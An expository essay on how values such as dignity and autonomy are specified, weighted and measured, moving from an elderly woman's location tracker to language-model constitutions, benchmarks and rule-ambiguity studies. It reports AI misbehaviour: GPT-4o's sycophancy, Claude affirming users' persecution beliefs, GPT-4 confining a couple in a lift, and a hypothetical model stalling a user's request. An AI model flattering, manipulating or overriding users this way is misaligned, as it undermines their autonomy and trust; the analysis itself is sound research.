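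Of three criteria, Joan's son picks being found quickly as the most important and ease of charging as the least. He rates being found as twice as important as walking unseen and eight times as important as charging, and walking unseen as four times as important as charging. His answers are consistent because 2 × 4 = 8. The weights must add up to 1, so being found gets 8/13, walking unseen 4/13 and charging 1/13. When someone's answers are inconsistent, the method finds the weights that minimize the largest mismatch with those answers, and the size of that mismatch measures the inconsistency.

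The team then scores each design out of ten:

| | Being found quickly | Walking unseen | Ease of charging | Total with the son's weights | Total with Joan's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary alert | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Late alert | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

Joan's weights are the same as her son's, except that she puts walking unseen first and being found second. The weights show that they disagree about which matters more, not about what the devices do, so further testing of the devices won't settle their disagreement.

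The team can't tell from the numbers whose weights to use. The numbers record what Joan and her son care about, which was the starting point of Manders-Huits's objection, and a consistent set of answers can still be unreasonable. Averaging the two sets of weights doesn't decide between the designs either, because both then score 6.9.

### When the options are on a par

Two designs can have the same total score without being equally good, so a tie alone doesn't justify tossing a coin. Joseph Raz, whose conditions for autonomy include having real options, used a test for this. If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one should make it the better of the two. Suppose the engineers fit the late alert with a slightly better charger, which raises its charging score from 6 to 7 and its total to 7.0, against 6.9 for the other design. Going by the totals, the team should now choose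 the late alert. But hardly anyone would think a slightly better charger is enough to decide whether Joan's son should be able to find her an hour sooner. The designs were therefore not exactly equal before the change, even though neither was better.

When neither design seems better, there are several possible explanations. The makers may not know which is better, in which case more evidence could help. The designs may be *incomparable*, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Or they may be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal.

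Safety and privacy seem at least partly comparable here, because extreme cases are easy to judge. A tracker that found Joan one minute sooner by publishing her location on a website would plainly be worse than the late alert. If people can compare the two values in that case, it would be strange if they became incomparable whenever the choice was close.

Weighting fails whether the options are incomparable or on a par. If they are incomparable, no weights are correct, and the ranking is an artefact of the arithmetic. If they are on a par, the weights are more precise than the values themselves, and an improvement as trivial as a charger can change the result. The spreadsheet will still produce a winner, so before relying on it, a team can check how much the weights must change to alter the order, and whether a trivial improvement reverses it. If a trivial improvement does reverse the order,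 the team should record that it made a choice, and who made it.

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so help to make it right for them. This is a reason to let Joan make this choice as far as she is able, because the makers would otherwise commit her to a life that suits somebody else. They can build both alerts into one device and let her choose with her son's help.

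### Changing the design or the arrangements around it

Sometimes a team can reduce a conflict without deciding which value matters more. The late alert is already an attempt at this. The device keeps Joan's location private and shares it only when she is overdue or asks for help, so most of her safety no longer depends on someone watching her.

Friedman and colleagues advise designing a technology and the policies around it together. At one large software company, people risked their reputations when they contributed to a shared knowledge base or asked questions on it. The designers allowed anonymous posts, and the project also addressed how managers would treat contributions in annual performance reviews. Either measure alone would have left some people unprotected. In Joan's case, her son could agree not to phone her until she is overdue, and the shopkeepers on her route could have his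 number.

Redesign rarely removes a conflict altogether. If Joan falls ten minutes into her walk and can't press the button, she will lie there for 80 minutes before the device alerts anyone. A fall detector would shorten the wait, but each false alarm would reveal her location to her son. The makers could let Joan cancel an alarm within a minute, but that would help only on days when she remembers what the sound means.

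## How are dignity and autonomy specified for general-purpose language models?

The makers of Joan's tracker knew who would wear it, where she walked and what could go wrong, but the makers of a chatbot know none of this about most of its users. Suppose three people type "Write my resignation letter". The first has planned to leave for months and just wants the letter finished. The second is furious after a meeting and will feel differently tomorrow. The third has a husband beside her who wants her to stay at home. A design team that studied only the first person could sensibly require the model to write the letter at once. For the second, it could require the model to suggest waiting until tomorrow, and for the third, to find a way to ask whether anyone is pressing her. But each requirement suits only one of them, and the model receives the same four words from all three.

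Lawmakers also write rules for cases they have never seen. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on why this is hard. Lawmakers don't know the facts of future cases, and they haven't fully decided what they are aiming at. A chatbot's developer can reduce the ignorance of facts by having the model ask questions. But even if the model knew everything about the woman and her husband, the developer would still have to settle the aim by deciding whether respecting her autonomy means writing the letter or helping her think.

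### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic published the first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic made the change partly because Claude struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations.

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), respect for autonomy is part of being helpful, and it covers people's right to make decisions "within their own purview". Anthropic does not define autonomy and uses ethical words in their ordinary sense, which gives little guidance when a word has several. But it does specify that if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally put their autonomy before their welfare. Claude also may not influence people by bypassing their rational agency,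 which is close to Gerald Dworkin's condition that no outside influence make a person's motives alien to them. Whether someone's reliance on Claude is fine depends partly on whether they would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Frankfurt's view. An engineer could therefore work out a conception of autonomy from this guidance.

OpenAI first released its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. The version of 29 October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises facilitating agency as strengthening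 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about the limits of acting on what a user would endorse on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise this "when appropriate" and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". If what counts is what the furious employee would endorse on reflection, a model confident that she would calm down might have grounds for stalling. Under OpenAI's rule, it can warn her once and then has to write the letter.

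An instruction to warn users "when appropriate" does not specify how many needless warnings are acceptable for each useful one. Suppose a million users ask for help with an angry email, and 2% of them, or 20,000, would later regret sending it. If GPT warns 80% of those users and 5% of everyone else, it will give 16,000 useful warnings and 49,000 needless ones. A friend who knows the sender well can decide whether to say something in that one case, but a developer has to accept some ratio of useful to needless warnings across all users.

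Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of deontological principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. Outsiders can check rules more easily than character. A tester can see whether GPT revealed something it should have kept private, but would find it much harder to tell whether Claude acted as a good and wise agent would.

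OpenAI also specifies its values through examples. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one in which a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and a message it later drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. OpenAI calls the principle contextual integrity, which is one of the three conceptions of privacy that van de Poel compared for a health app. But the example does little to explain why OpenAI chose it, because designers who thought of privacy as secrecy or control would also keep the pregnancy out of the message. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the new examples, whose answers are overdetermined, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A more instructive example would have the woman ask for a message explaining why she will be away every second Tuesday, when her manager knows about the pregnancy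 but her team does not.

### Dignity gets less attention

Dignity is not one of OpenAI's five values. The closest is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with red-line principles under which human rights are paramount and the models must not be used to undermine human autonomy, without defining either term. Mowshowitz reports that these principles are unchanged in the 2026 version.

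Anthropic lets businesses build products on Claude and restrict what it does, but they may not have it demean users in ways those users would not want. A tester could check this norm by instructing Claude to mock anyone who misspells a word and seeing whether it obeys. The exception for treatment that users want is sensible, since a comedian may ask for a savage review of her own jokes.

The same exception makes Anthropic's norm fit better with dignity as felt respect, which depends on how the person takes a remark, than with Kantian dignity. For Kant, nobody can waive their dignity, so a user's consent would not settle whether an insult was permissible. The norm may also fail a user who has adapted to contempt. Someone whose family has always called him stupid might ask a chatbot to do the same, and the model would have to judge whether he wants this in the way the comedian does. A norm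 against demeaning users also does not by itself protect other people, such as the manager whom the furious employee wants to ridicule in her letter.

### Letting others fill in the context

Neither developer tries to specify every setting. OpenAI writes the rules that apply everywhere, companies that use its models add instructions for their own products, and users direct the model within those rules and instructions. Users can explicitly override some of OpenAI's principles, and hints from the context can override weaker defaults. A user who says "don't second-guess me" sets part of the specification herself, much as McDougall wanted cancer patients to set the values used to rank their treatments.

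OpenAI's new memory guidance restricts how far the model can do this on her behalf. According to KIberblick, GPT should not turn a request made in one setting into a lasting preference unless the user says so, and inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If the employee said "just do it" about a spreadsheet last month, the model should not apply that to her resignation.

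Developers can also write separate norms for particular groups of users. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an August 2026 update that clarified which relational interactions with the model are appropriate for teenagers. Such norms supply some of the context that a general-purpose system lacks, provided the model can identify teenage users.

A company usually adds its instructions in a *system prompt*, a text that takes precedence over the user's messages and is normally hidden from the user. Suppose the employee types her request into her employer's own chatbot, whose system prompt tells the model to talk staff out of leaving. She might mistake the doubts it raises for impartial advice. Dworkin would object to this influence because it works only while she doesn't know about it. System prompts can also change quickly. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who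 Controls the Conversation?*, document how xAI added and removed instructions about politically incorrect claims and independent analysis in its Grok chatbot within one week of July 2025. Publishing a prompt therefore helps users only if the company also publishes the changes.

### How a written principle enters training

Publishing a principle does not make a model follow it. Anthropic's original method, *Constitutional AI*, trains the model on its own judgements of how well replies satisfy written principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the steps:

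1. Researchers take a model trained to follow instructions, even harmful ones, and collect its replies to harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model critiques each reply in light of one principle, picked at random from the constitution.
3. The original model revises the reply to meet the critique. The critique and revision are repeated a fixed number of times, with a newly drawn principle each time.
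4. Researchers train a new model on the revised replies, together with replies to ordinary requests.
5. The new model writes pairs of replies, and a judge, which is also a model, decides which reply in each pair better follows a randomly drawn principle. These *preference judgements* then steer further training towards the kinds of reply that won.

Drawing principles at random gives each one a weight that the drafters may not have intended. In a hypothetical constitution of 50 principles, one of which concerns dignity, a reply revised four times has about an 8% chance of being revised under that principle at least once, and the judge would use it in 2% of comparisons. If the drafters added three rewordings of a principle about violence, violence would be drawn four times as often as dignity, though they might think they had only clarified the text.

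The judge also has to decide what the principle means. Suppose it must pick the reply that is more respectful of the user's autonomy. Reply A contains only the resignation letter, and Reply B adds a question about whether the user has another job to go to. A judge that equates autonomy with freedom from interference picks A, and one that equates it with reflective choice picks B. If the judge switched between the two meanings at random, the comparisons would cancel out and the model would learn nothing about autonomy. He and colleagues measured how much models disagree about such rules.

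A value that is missing from the rules may get no protection. In another of He and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, and it overrides the second, which requires obedience to humans. GPT-4 was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple asked to go to the lobby. It locked them in and released them only later, when it judged that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good. It considered their freedom only to the extent that confinement might harm them.

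Developers have since changed their methods. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the new constitution to produce synthetic training data and rank replies. OpenAI is exploring new ways to train models on its five values and will report the results. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

*SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI linked the problem to training changes, including an additional reward based on user feedback. Flattery threatens autonomy, but users may reward it. The furious employee, for example, would probably enjoy hearing that her resignation was brave. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests of how well its models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

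### Asking the public to write the principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which the public drafted a constitution. About 1,000 adults in the United States used Polis, an online platform for proposing statements and voting on those of others. They submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Polis sorts participants into groups with similar opinions, and the constitution consisted of statements that reached a set level of agreement within the groups.

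The organisers then rewrote these statements in the form that the training method needed, "Choose the response that is more X", which changed their meaning. To use an invented example, "AI should never humiliate the person using it" would become "Choose the response that is less humiliating", which ranks responses but forbids none. If both responses humiliate the user, the judge still picks one, and training makes that kind of response more likely.

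Other statements don't fit the form at all. One participant proposed that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This is a demand about how a company trains its models, so a judge can't use it to choose the better of two replies about, say, gardening. Another proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations. He and colleagues cite these two proposals as an example of conflicting principles, and also criticise phrases such as "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" for giving no clear guidance. Courts can consult legislatures' records of what they meant, but the judge in the training process sees only the rewritten sentence, without the discussion or the votes behind it.

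Professional drafters can lose meaning in the same way. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and should act towards one another in a spirit of brotherhood. Anthropic's 2023 constitution turned this article into an instruction to choose the response that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood, which does not mention dignity.

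OpenAI avoided some of these problems in August 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to contentious prompts. It compared their rankings with the Model Spec, found that the two mostly agreed, and changed some passages where they did not. Participants didn't have to express their views as rules, so nobody had to rewrite their words. But OpenAI still had to infer rules from the rankings, and it decided which disagreements justified a change. For example, participants who preferred a blunt reply to a gentle one might have valued honesty or just disliked long answers.

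In a study published in April 2026, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users about system prompts. Respondents gave priority to protecting privacy and avoiding bias. Most wanted to know what the prompts contain and to have meaningful control over them, though what they counted as meaningful depended on which aspect of the system's behaviour was involved. This was research, so no company had agreed to act on the answers. The 2026 constitution is mainly the work of Amanda Askell at Anthropic, with contributions from many others, including several Claude models.

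### HumanAgencyBench

Researchers have also tried to make autonomy measurable. In September 2025, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark with six dimensions. They used language models to write and screen messages from imaginary users, gave these messages to AI assistants, and had another model score each reply. The middle column contains invented replies that show what each dimension could mean for the resignation letter, and the third column gives the account of autonomy that seems closest.

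| Dimension | A good reply to the employee | Closest account of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks when she intends to leave before writing the letter | Acting on one's own reasons, which the model first has to know |
| Avoid value manipulation | Does not try to make her care more about loyalty to the firm | Dworkin's ban on alien influences |
| Correct misinformation | Tells her that her notice period is longer than she thinks | Reflection without distortion |
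| Defer important decisions | Leaves the decision to resign to her | Basic autonomy, the right to decide for oneself |
| Encourage learning | Explains how such letters work so that she can write the next one | Competence, in self-determination theory |
| Maintain social boundaries | Does not offer itself as a replacement for the colleagues she will lose | Relational accounts |

Sturgeon and colleagues found that language models' support for human agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers and between dimensions of agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better.

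The result for Anthropic's models shows why an average over the six dimensions is hard to interpret. In the average, a model can offset its attempts to change people's values by often asking questions and correcting mistakes, even though many philosophers would consider those attempts the more serious failing. A team that set a minimum for each dimension, as Joan's team did for safety and privacy, might rank the models differently. How a model tries to change a user's values would also matter. Openly arguing that she should forgive her manager gives her reasons she can reject, whereas frightening her with invented statistics does not.

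Rewarding a model for encouraging learning can also conflict with what the user wants. The employee who has planned her departure for months may not want to learn to write resignation letters. By Anthropic's standard, relying on Claude for this is fine if she would endorse it on reflection, so teaching her would waste her time.

None of the six dimensions corresponds to Raz's condition that people have an adequate range of options, so an assistant could score perfectly while helping someone choose between two bad jobs. Because the users are imaginary, no one can tell whether a reply left them freer.

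### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers on 1.5 million real conversations with Claude to look for three ways an exchange could disempower the user. The user might form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word, and some users later told Claude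 that they regretted sending them.

This study comes closest to the accounts of Frankfurt and Dworkin, because it mainly examines whether people's judgements and actions are authentically theirs. A user who asked for a resignation letter after weeks of thought would not count as disempowered just because Claude wrote all of it. But a transcript is poor evidence of what someone really values. The classifiers could identify the potential for disempowerment much more easily than disempowerment itself, and the woman whose husband dictates her messages might look like a user who knows what she wants.

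Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This is a problem for any developer who trains a model on users' approval, and it supports the worry that people can feel free, or at least satisfied, while someone else is steering them. It also limits what public input can achieve, because a survey of preferences will not protect people's autonomy if they vote for the replies that flatter them.

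The potential for disempowerment also became more common over the period studied. The researchers could not establish why. The increase could reflect changes in who uses Claude and what they discuss, as well as changes in the model. Like HumanAgencyBench, the study does not assess whether people have good options outside the conversation. Someone may ask a chatbot for moral judgements because they have nobody else to ask, and if the model declined, they would be no more autonomous than before.

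### Handing over the task

An agent could go further than a chatbot and send the resignation letter from the employee's account. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people value when they delegate tasks to agents. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They used a language model to pick out first-person accounts and label each with a value, the part of the agent involved, and whether the value was met. This left 73,093 posts.

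The researchers combined autonomy, human welfare and calmness into a group called Autonomous Operation. Users described the value as met in 77.3% of the posts in this group, the highest rate of the six groups. Equitable Access had the lowest, at 42.8%. Users' values were usually met in five of the six groups when they described what the agent had delivered, but mostly unmet in all six when they described supervising it.

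Testing the model's replies would miss much of this. Relative to how often people mentioned each part of the agent, values came up most around the conditions users set for its work: its running costs, the files and accounts it could access, the records it kept, when it needed permission, and how they installed it. The underlying language model was not among the parts where values came up most. Designers who want to protect the autonomy of someone delegating a task should therefore work on permissions and spending limits as well as on how the model replies. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Similarly, an agent helping with the resignation letter would draft freely but send nothing to an employer without confirmation.

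The percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests. People who post about an open-source agent on Reddit are probably more technical than most users. Six people checked the labels on 400 posts, but they could see the model's labels, and the researchers had used the same posts to develop their categories. Among posts in which the user reported exposure to risk, only 10.7% described the value as met, but that figure is low almost by definition, since someone whose agent has just leaked a password is unlikely to write that it supported her privacy.

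The categories also left little room for dignity. Ma and colleagues started from value sensitive design's list of thirteen values, which does not include dignity, and removed courtesy because they thought politeness had little to do with delegating work. A user who felt that an agent had talked down to her would have had no obvious category for that complaint. They also studied only users' own accounts, which left out people such as a colleague who receives a blunt message from a user's agent and doesn't know that an agent wrote it.

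## Do different people give the same value the same meaning?

On an emergency ward, a nurse may find "Bed 4, now" a perfectly respectful message from a colleague's AI agent. She might find the same bluntness demeaning in a message about her sick leave. A hospital would therefore have good reason to specify respect differently in the two contexts, allowing the first message and forbidding the second. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, make a similar point about height, which can be measured differently for different purposes without inconsistency. Shoes don't normally count towards a person's height, but they can matter to someone designing a workspace, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may matter more than standing height.

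Two wards would be inconsistent if they sent the same kind of message about sick leave but only one team required the agent to soften it. Asking each team what it would build if it moved to the other ward can show whether a difference is justified. If both would keep their own design, the difference comes from the teams rather than the wards. Both designs may still be defensible, since a value can have several reasonable specifications, but a nurse who works on both wards could fairly ask why the hospital's respect for her depends on which ward she is working on.

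The most direct test would be to give several design teams the same value and context, then compare their requirements. Bednar and Spiekermann's student exercise came close, because 18 teams analysed the same telemedicine platform, but their task was to identify values rather than turn a given value into requirements. Three other research groups have studied a later step, when the rules are already written. They measure *interpretive ambiguity*, the extent to which reasonable readers disagree about what a rule implies for particular cases.

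### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules for a single reply, each beginning "Your response must". They asked five open-weight language models whether chatbot replies in 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, complied with these rules. The models judged all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations and the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

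*Entropy* measures how much the judges disagree. If a share *p* of the judges say a reply complies, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required replies to clearly recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment. The models disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, and its average entropy was 0.81. They disagreed about a rule against torture and degrading treatment in only 24%.

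These figures probably overstate how much the models disagree about what equality is. Many people use chatbots for tasks such as spreadsheets, where a reply neither recognises nor denies a right to equality. One judge may fail such a reply because it does not mention equality, while another may pass it because it does nothing unequal. As He and colleagues point out, constitutional training does not first check whether a rule applies to a conversation.

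They also tested whether models read rules narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of the words, or broadly, by the rule's purpose. They selected conversations where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, then checked which verdict a model had reached without instructions. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall. Broad readings dominated completely for rules about existential risk and about encouraging life, liberty and personal security. But most models narrowly read the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism and the rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions.

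The difference could matter to the woman whose husband wants her to resign. Under a broad reading, a rule to encourage liberty might require the chatbot to ask whether anyone is pressuring her, but under a narrow one it may have no bearing on a resignation letter.

### Telling the judges how to read, and rewriting the rules

He and colleagues tried two ways of reducing disagreement. One was to write 12 instructions based on the principles American judges use to interpret statutes. One of these instructions is to treat a list as complete and assume that anything missing from it was left out deliberately.

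Without instructions, the five most disputed rules had average entropies between 0.56 and 0.81. The most effective instruction for each rule lowered that range to between 0.40 and 0.57. No instruction worked best for every rule. For a rule about preferring human control, an instruction to treat lists as complete reduced entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, but an instruction not to stretch the rule to cases it doesn't cover raised it slightly, to 0.67. Even with the best instruction, the equality rule had an entropy of 0.55, so the judges were still far from agreement on it.

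The other approach was to change the rules themselves. A small language model rewrote five rules, and in the more successful version its training rewarded it for producing rules that got consistent verdicts and stayed close to the original wording. These are the best rewritten versions:

| Subject of the rule | Original demand | Rewritten demand | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
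| Torture, cruelty and degrading treatment | Discourage and oppose it | Do not promote or condone it | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, independence, reputation and family | Respect them | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | Respect the right | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
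| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rules became clearer partly because they now require less. Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that her manager makes her stand in a corner when she misses a target, and asks only for help with her timesheet. If the chatbot helps with the timesheet and ignores the rest, it follows the new rule because it has not condoned degrading treatment, but it arguably breaks the old one because it has not opposed that treatment. A majority of the seven people who compared the two versions found no substantial change in meaning, but the change could matter to this employee.

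The low figures in the last column also come from a single model that judged each reply 12 times, once under each instruction, which is a much easier test than agreement between different models. The equality rule had an entropy of at most 0.029 when one model read it in several ways, but it was the most disputed rule when five models read it. The rewritten rules might also do worse with five models, but He and colleagues do not report that test.

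An automatic search for wording that judges agree on can also lose a rule's original meaning. In a version without the special training, the rule on long-term risks became a requirement that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but six of the seven people who checked this rule thought its meaning had changed significantly, and the seventh was unsure.

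### The DELTA score

People can disagree about how to apply a rule that sounds clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures ambiguity by asking a varied group of raters whether a rule permits particular cases. The disagreement on a case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the raters' average judgment, from 0 to 1, that the rule permits it. The rule's DELTA score is the average disagreement over all cases.

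The formula comes from the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict, 2*x*(1 − *x*). This chance is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose ten people apply the rule "the assistant must respect the user's autonomy" to two cases. In the first, a user asks for a resignation letter and the assistant suggests that she wait until tomorrow. Seven people think the rule permits this and three think it doesn't, so the disagreement score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. In the second, the assistant tells her that her notice period is longer than she thinks. Nine people think the rule permits this and one doesn't, so the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The rule's average score across the two cases is 0.60. Each case's score is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn at random would conflict, which is 18% in the second case even with a nine-to-one majority.

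Each rater answers two questions, whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule against using AI for homework and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A rater may think the rule neither permits nor prohibits this, and that judgment counts as 0.5.

If all ten raters gave that answer, the case would get the maximum score of 1, even though they all agree. It would also score 1 if five raters were sure the rule permits something and five were sure it doesn't. The researchers' formula can be split into a part for each rater's own indecision and a part for differences between raters, and a team should look at the two separately. If everyone is undecided, the rule doesn't cover the case and the team can extend the rule. If people are sure but divided, they may have different conceptions of autonomy, and adding detail won't help unless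 the team chooses between those conceptions.

Collecting judgments from people is slow, so Dong and colleagues also built an automated version in which language models write the cases and judge them. To check it, they wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a rule modelled on the legal test for incitement. Thirty Americans, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, applied each policy to 20 cases based on real campus controversies. The automated and human scores ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse.

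A correlation of 0.48 means the two rankings share only about 23% of their variation, and the test covered one subject in one country. A team could use the automated score to choose which rules to test with people first, but not to conclude that nurses and patients would read a rule the same way.

### Does vagueness help people agree?

Dong and colleagues found that vaguer proposals did not reliably get broader support in any of four online public discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They were testing an idea used to defend words like "dignity", that people can support a vague word together because each person supplies their own meaning. Participants had voted on one another's proposals, and software had sorted the participants into two opposing groups. The study measured a proposal's breadth of support by its approval rate in whichever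 group liked it less.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a British experiment in which an AI system drafted statements for small groups to agree on. In groups that started out divided, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while disagreement changed little. Vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiastic support without winning over opponents.

This gives a team a reason to tell stakeholders exactly what it plans to build. It is weaker evidence about treaties and constitutions, because diplomats who sign a vague clause may know that it is vague and want to postpone the argument. The results are also only correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from the automated version, which nobody had checked against people in these discussions.

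### When the principles are fixed but the method isn't

People who agree on every principle can still reach different decisions if they combine the principles differently. Suppose a constitution's principles are that replies should be brief, answer the question and not demean the user. Reply A is short and direct but sneers at the user, and Reply B is long and rambling but polite. A judge who counts each principle equally would choose A, which does better on the first two, while a judge who thinks contempt outweighs the other two would choose B. Both judges have followed the constitution, because it doesn't specify how to weigh the principles.

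Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They took three collections of people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies and had language models infer lists of principles that might explain those choices. They then applied each list to new pairs in different ways. A language model that read the whole list and picked a reply agreed with a majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both picked at random.

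This figure compares two methods of applying a constitution, not two people. Clifford and colleagues also compared how different models read single principles. When two models both thought that a principle applied, they chose the same reply about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice chose the same reply about 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore noise that also occurs within a single model, but some of it reflects different readings of the same words.

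Filtering out poor principles and rewriting mediocre ones raised agreement between the model and the majority vote from 73% to 78%, but hardly changed agreement between different models. This is another reason to doubt that rules rewritten for one model will be equally clear to others.

The same study also shows that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. With the improved principles, the model and the majority vote each matched people's real choices only about 65% of the time. They disagreed on about 22% of pairs, and in each of those cases exactly one of them matched the person's choice, so they agreed on the reply the person had rejected in roughly 24% of pairs.

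### Agreement on the wrong reading

A measure is *reliable* if it gives stable results, and it has *construct validity* if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure of validity in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The software added up a claimant's pay over a month that started when they made their claim. If wages of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and 29 April, it could record a monthly income of £2,000 and cut the claimant's benefit. The measure was still reliable, because the software would calculate the same figure each time from the same payments.

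Everyone on a panel could share the same mistaken view of autonomy. Suppose all ten raters think an assistant respects a user's autonomy whenever it does what she asks without comment. Their agreement would give the rule a DELTA score of 0 on these cases, but an assistant following it would write whatever the woman's husband dictated.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists several components of construct validity that a team could test. For *content validity*, the team would check whether its reading of autonomy covers everything relevant, including pressure from other people and interference by the assistant. For *convergent validity*, it could compare the judges' verdicts with another measure, such as users' own reports of feeling pressured. For *predictive validity*, it could ask users a month later whether they regretted sending their letters,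 and see whether regret was rarer where the judges had approved the reply. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that such checks are still uncommon in AI evaluation in general.

Measures of ambiguity also need this kind of test, to see whether a high score predicts real disputes. The best evidence that Dong and colleagues cite comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and sometimes dispute whether an event has happened. Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal had a language model score how clearly the contracts were worded. If one contract later led to a dispute and another didn't, the disputed one would have the lower clarity score about three times out of four. The same may not hold for rules about dignity, which, unlike bets, have no date on which they are settled.

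Researchers also have to choose a conception of autonomy before they can test validity, because a suggestion to wait until tomorrow fits some conceptions and not others. Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure one understanding of a concept from disputes about which understanding to use. They consider the second kind disputes about values, and want people to have them openly. Turning such a dispute into mathematics makes it harder for the people most affected to take part.

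### Settling a question without anyone noticing

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating disagreement as a fault. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a word has several legitimate meanings and a language model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the matter. If a recruiter asks a model which of 200 applicants is the most qualified, "qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with colleagues. The model may answer with a name, and the recruiter may never realise that there were several meanings to choose from.

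People also often settle ambiguous questions, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because a few of them answer an enormous number of questions, users tend to treat a polished answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure for appeal. Their example is an American judge who asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The answer was yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge who settled this alone would have to publish reasons that another court could reject.

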